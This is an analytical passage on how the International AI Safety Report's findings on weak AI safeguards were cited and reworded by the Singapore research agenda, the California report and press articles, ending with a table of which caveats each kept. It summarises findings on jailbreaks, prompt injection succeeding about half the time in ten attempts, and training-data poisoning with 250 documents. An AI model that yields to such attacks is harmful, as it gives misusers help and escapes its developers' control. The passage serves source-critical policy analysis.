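The findings on safeguards clearly influenced the Singapore research agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* draws on the International AI Safety Report, as the 2025 agenda did. But many of the same people worked on these documents. Bengio and three of his senior advisers made up half of the eight-member committee that planned the 2025 agenda, and his scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, helped to coordinate the writing. The agreement between the documents therefore adds little independent support for the claim that safeguards are weak.

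### Campaigners and the case for open weights

Several people from campaign groups contributed to the Singapore agenda, including Mathias Kirk Bonde of ControlAI, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, and Mark Brakel and Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute. SaferAI had also reviewed the International AI Safety Report. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also worked on the agenda. All contributors to this text about safeguards took part as individuals, so their involvement does not mean that their organisations endorse it.

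*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also quotes a campaign statement in a passage on losing control of AI, the Center for AI Safety's declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also quotes Bengio's account of how widely experts disagree about loss of control. The findings on jailbreaks give the declaration little support because they concern people getting harmful help from a chatbot, not an AI system escaping human control.

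The best-known advocate to draw on the report is its Chair, Bengio. In an interview with Transformer about the 2026 edition, he said that the lag in managing AI's risks put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Speaking as a researcher, he argued that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest, as it had been with nuclear risks. The report itself makes no policy recommendations, so his political argument should not be cited as one of its findings.

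In the same interview, Bengio said the media and the public paid too little attention to the possibility that companies could use AI to create monopolies, or that politicians could use it against their opponents. Better protection against jailbreaks would do little to prevent either, because a company or government that controls a model does not need to get past its safeguards.

Defenders of open-weight models object on different grounds, arguing that evidence of a weak safeguard does not prove added harm. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues developed this argument before the International AI Safety Report appeared, and it features prominently in the California report. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers "center their calculus around the marginal risk" of AI, meaning the risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines.

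Bengio used the idea mainly to judge open-weight models, whereas Bommasani and colleagues apply it to all general-purpose models and compare them with older technologies. This comparison helps with the problem of small increases that add up, because pre-chatbot search engines are a fixed baseline. The advantage disappears, though, if society gets used to each new generation of AI and treats it as part of the baseline.

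The California report acknowledges that open-weight models may be easier to misuse, but also that they benefit science, competition and privacy, and that their developers have so far been more transparent on average than developers of closed models. Bommasani and colleagues cite other research for the danger of misuse, and do not mention in this passage that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models. A supporter of open release could accept that finding and still ask how much harm removing the safeguards makes possible.

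### From "limited robustness" to "50 per cent"

Coverage of the January 2025 edition tended to follow the report's headings. Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*, written for compliance professionals, quotes the statements that training methods "remain fundamentally limited" and that adversarial training "provides limited robustness against attacks". Both come from the key information box in section 3.4.1. The second is a heading in the report, and Global Relay's list omits the explanation under it, that attackers can get round adversarial training with low to moderate effort. Like its title, the article puts more emphasis on the choices people make about AI.

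An accurate summary could also leave out the weakness of safeguards. The law firm Wiggin summarised the key findings at the front of the report and ended with what it called "a more optimistic message", that people's choices will determine AI's future. Those key findings do not mention jailbreaks, so anyone who relied on them would not learn how easily people can get past safeguards.

The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* was published in November 2025. According to AAP's press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, "sophisticated hackers" could break safeguards about half the time with ten attempts, and could also compromise a model by adding as few as 250 malicious documents to its training data.

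The press release keeps the important point that the attackers are sophisticated. But "break safeguards" suggests that the figure covers every kind of protection, while the update gives it only for prompt injection. The release is also clearer about the number of attempts than about which models and tasks the researchers tested, so readers could easily repeat the figure where it does not apply.

In February 2026, articles on the second edition described both progress and continuing weakness. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that safeguards are improving, that circumventing them is "still possible", for instance with prompt injection, and that open-weight models are particularly susceptible. This reflects the findings well, although "still possible" could describe a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts or half the time. The full headline calls existing safety practices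 "insufficient" and leaves out the improvement.

Other coverage gave more space to how the safeguards work together. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary from a civil society project, emphasises layers of safeguards combined with measures that help society cope when those safeguards fail. The headline of Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* conveys only that individual defences fail, but the article also explains that developers no longer rely on any single one and instead combine refusal training, filters and tracking after release.

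Some of the misuse described in the coverage did not require defeating a safeguard. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, written for security professionals, begins its account of misuse with deepfakes and quotes the finding that many of the tools are free, anonymous and usable without technical expertise. A fraudster using such a tool may face no refusals, so improving the safeguards on leading chatbots would leave much of this harm unaddressed.

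Between the two editions, the typical description of safeguards in these articles changed from "limited" protection to protection that is improving but still fails. This partly reflects the 2026 edition's finding that attacks had become more difficult. The articles are too few to show how the press as a whole covered either edition.

### Which qualifications survived

The table compares six documents, from general references to specific claims about safeguards. The last two columns cover only the claim itself, so a document may include qualifications elsewhere that the claim omits.

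| Document | Claim | Where it comes from | Qualifications kept | Qualifications missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* | Better safeguards can reduce risk | The 2025 report in general | None needed, as it makes no claim about failure | – |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Evidence on hacking and biological attacks is growing but unclear | Key findings of the 2025 report | Uncertainty about harm | The specific uncertainty about novices |
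| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Attacks on modern systems "routinely" succeed | Chapter linked to section 3.4.1, with no citation for the sentence | None | Effort; unknown real-world use |
| Global Relay | Adversarial training gives "limited robustness" | Key information in section 3.4.1 | Partial protection | Effort; unknown real-world use |
| AAP | Hackers break safeguards about half the time in ten attempts | Second Key Update | Attackers' skill; number of attempts | Type of attack; models tested |
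| heise online | Safeguards are improving but people can still circumvent them | 2026 edition | Improvement | Effort; how often attacks succeed |

Of these six, only the Singapore agenda and the three press items make a claim about how well safeguards work, and only the Singapore agenda bases proposals on that claim. The selection does not cover parliamentary debates, Paris summit texts, submissions by campaign groups or the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, so it cannot show how common such citations are elsewhere.

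None of the four claims about safeguards includes the caveat that it is uncertain how widely people use jailbreaks to cause harm. The January 2025 report gives this caveat in the body of section 3.4.1 but not in the key findings, the executive summary or the section's key information box, so anyone who read only those summaries would have missed it. The key findings do include the uncertainty about biological attacks, and the California report repeated it largely intact.
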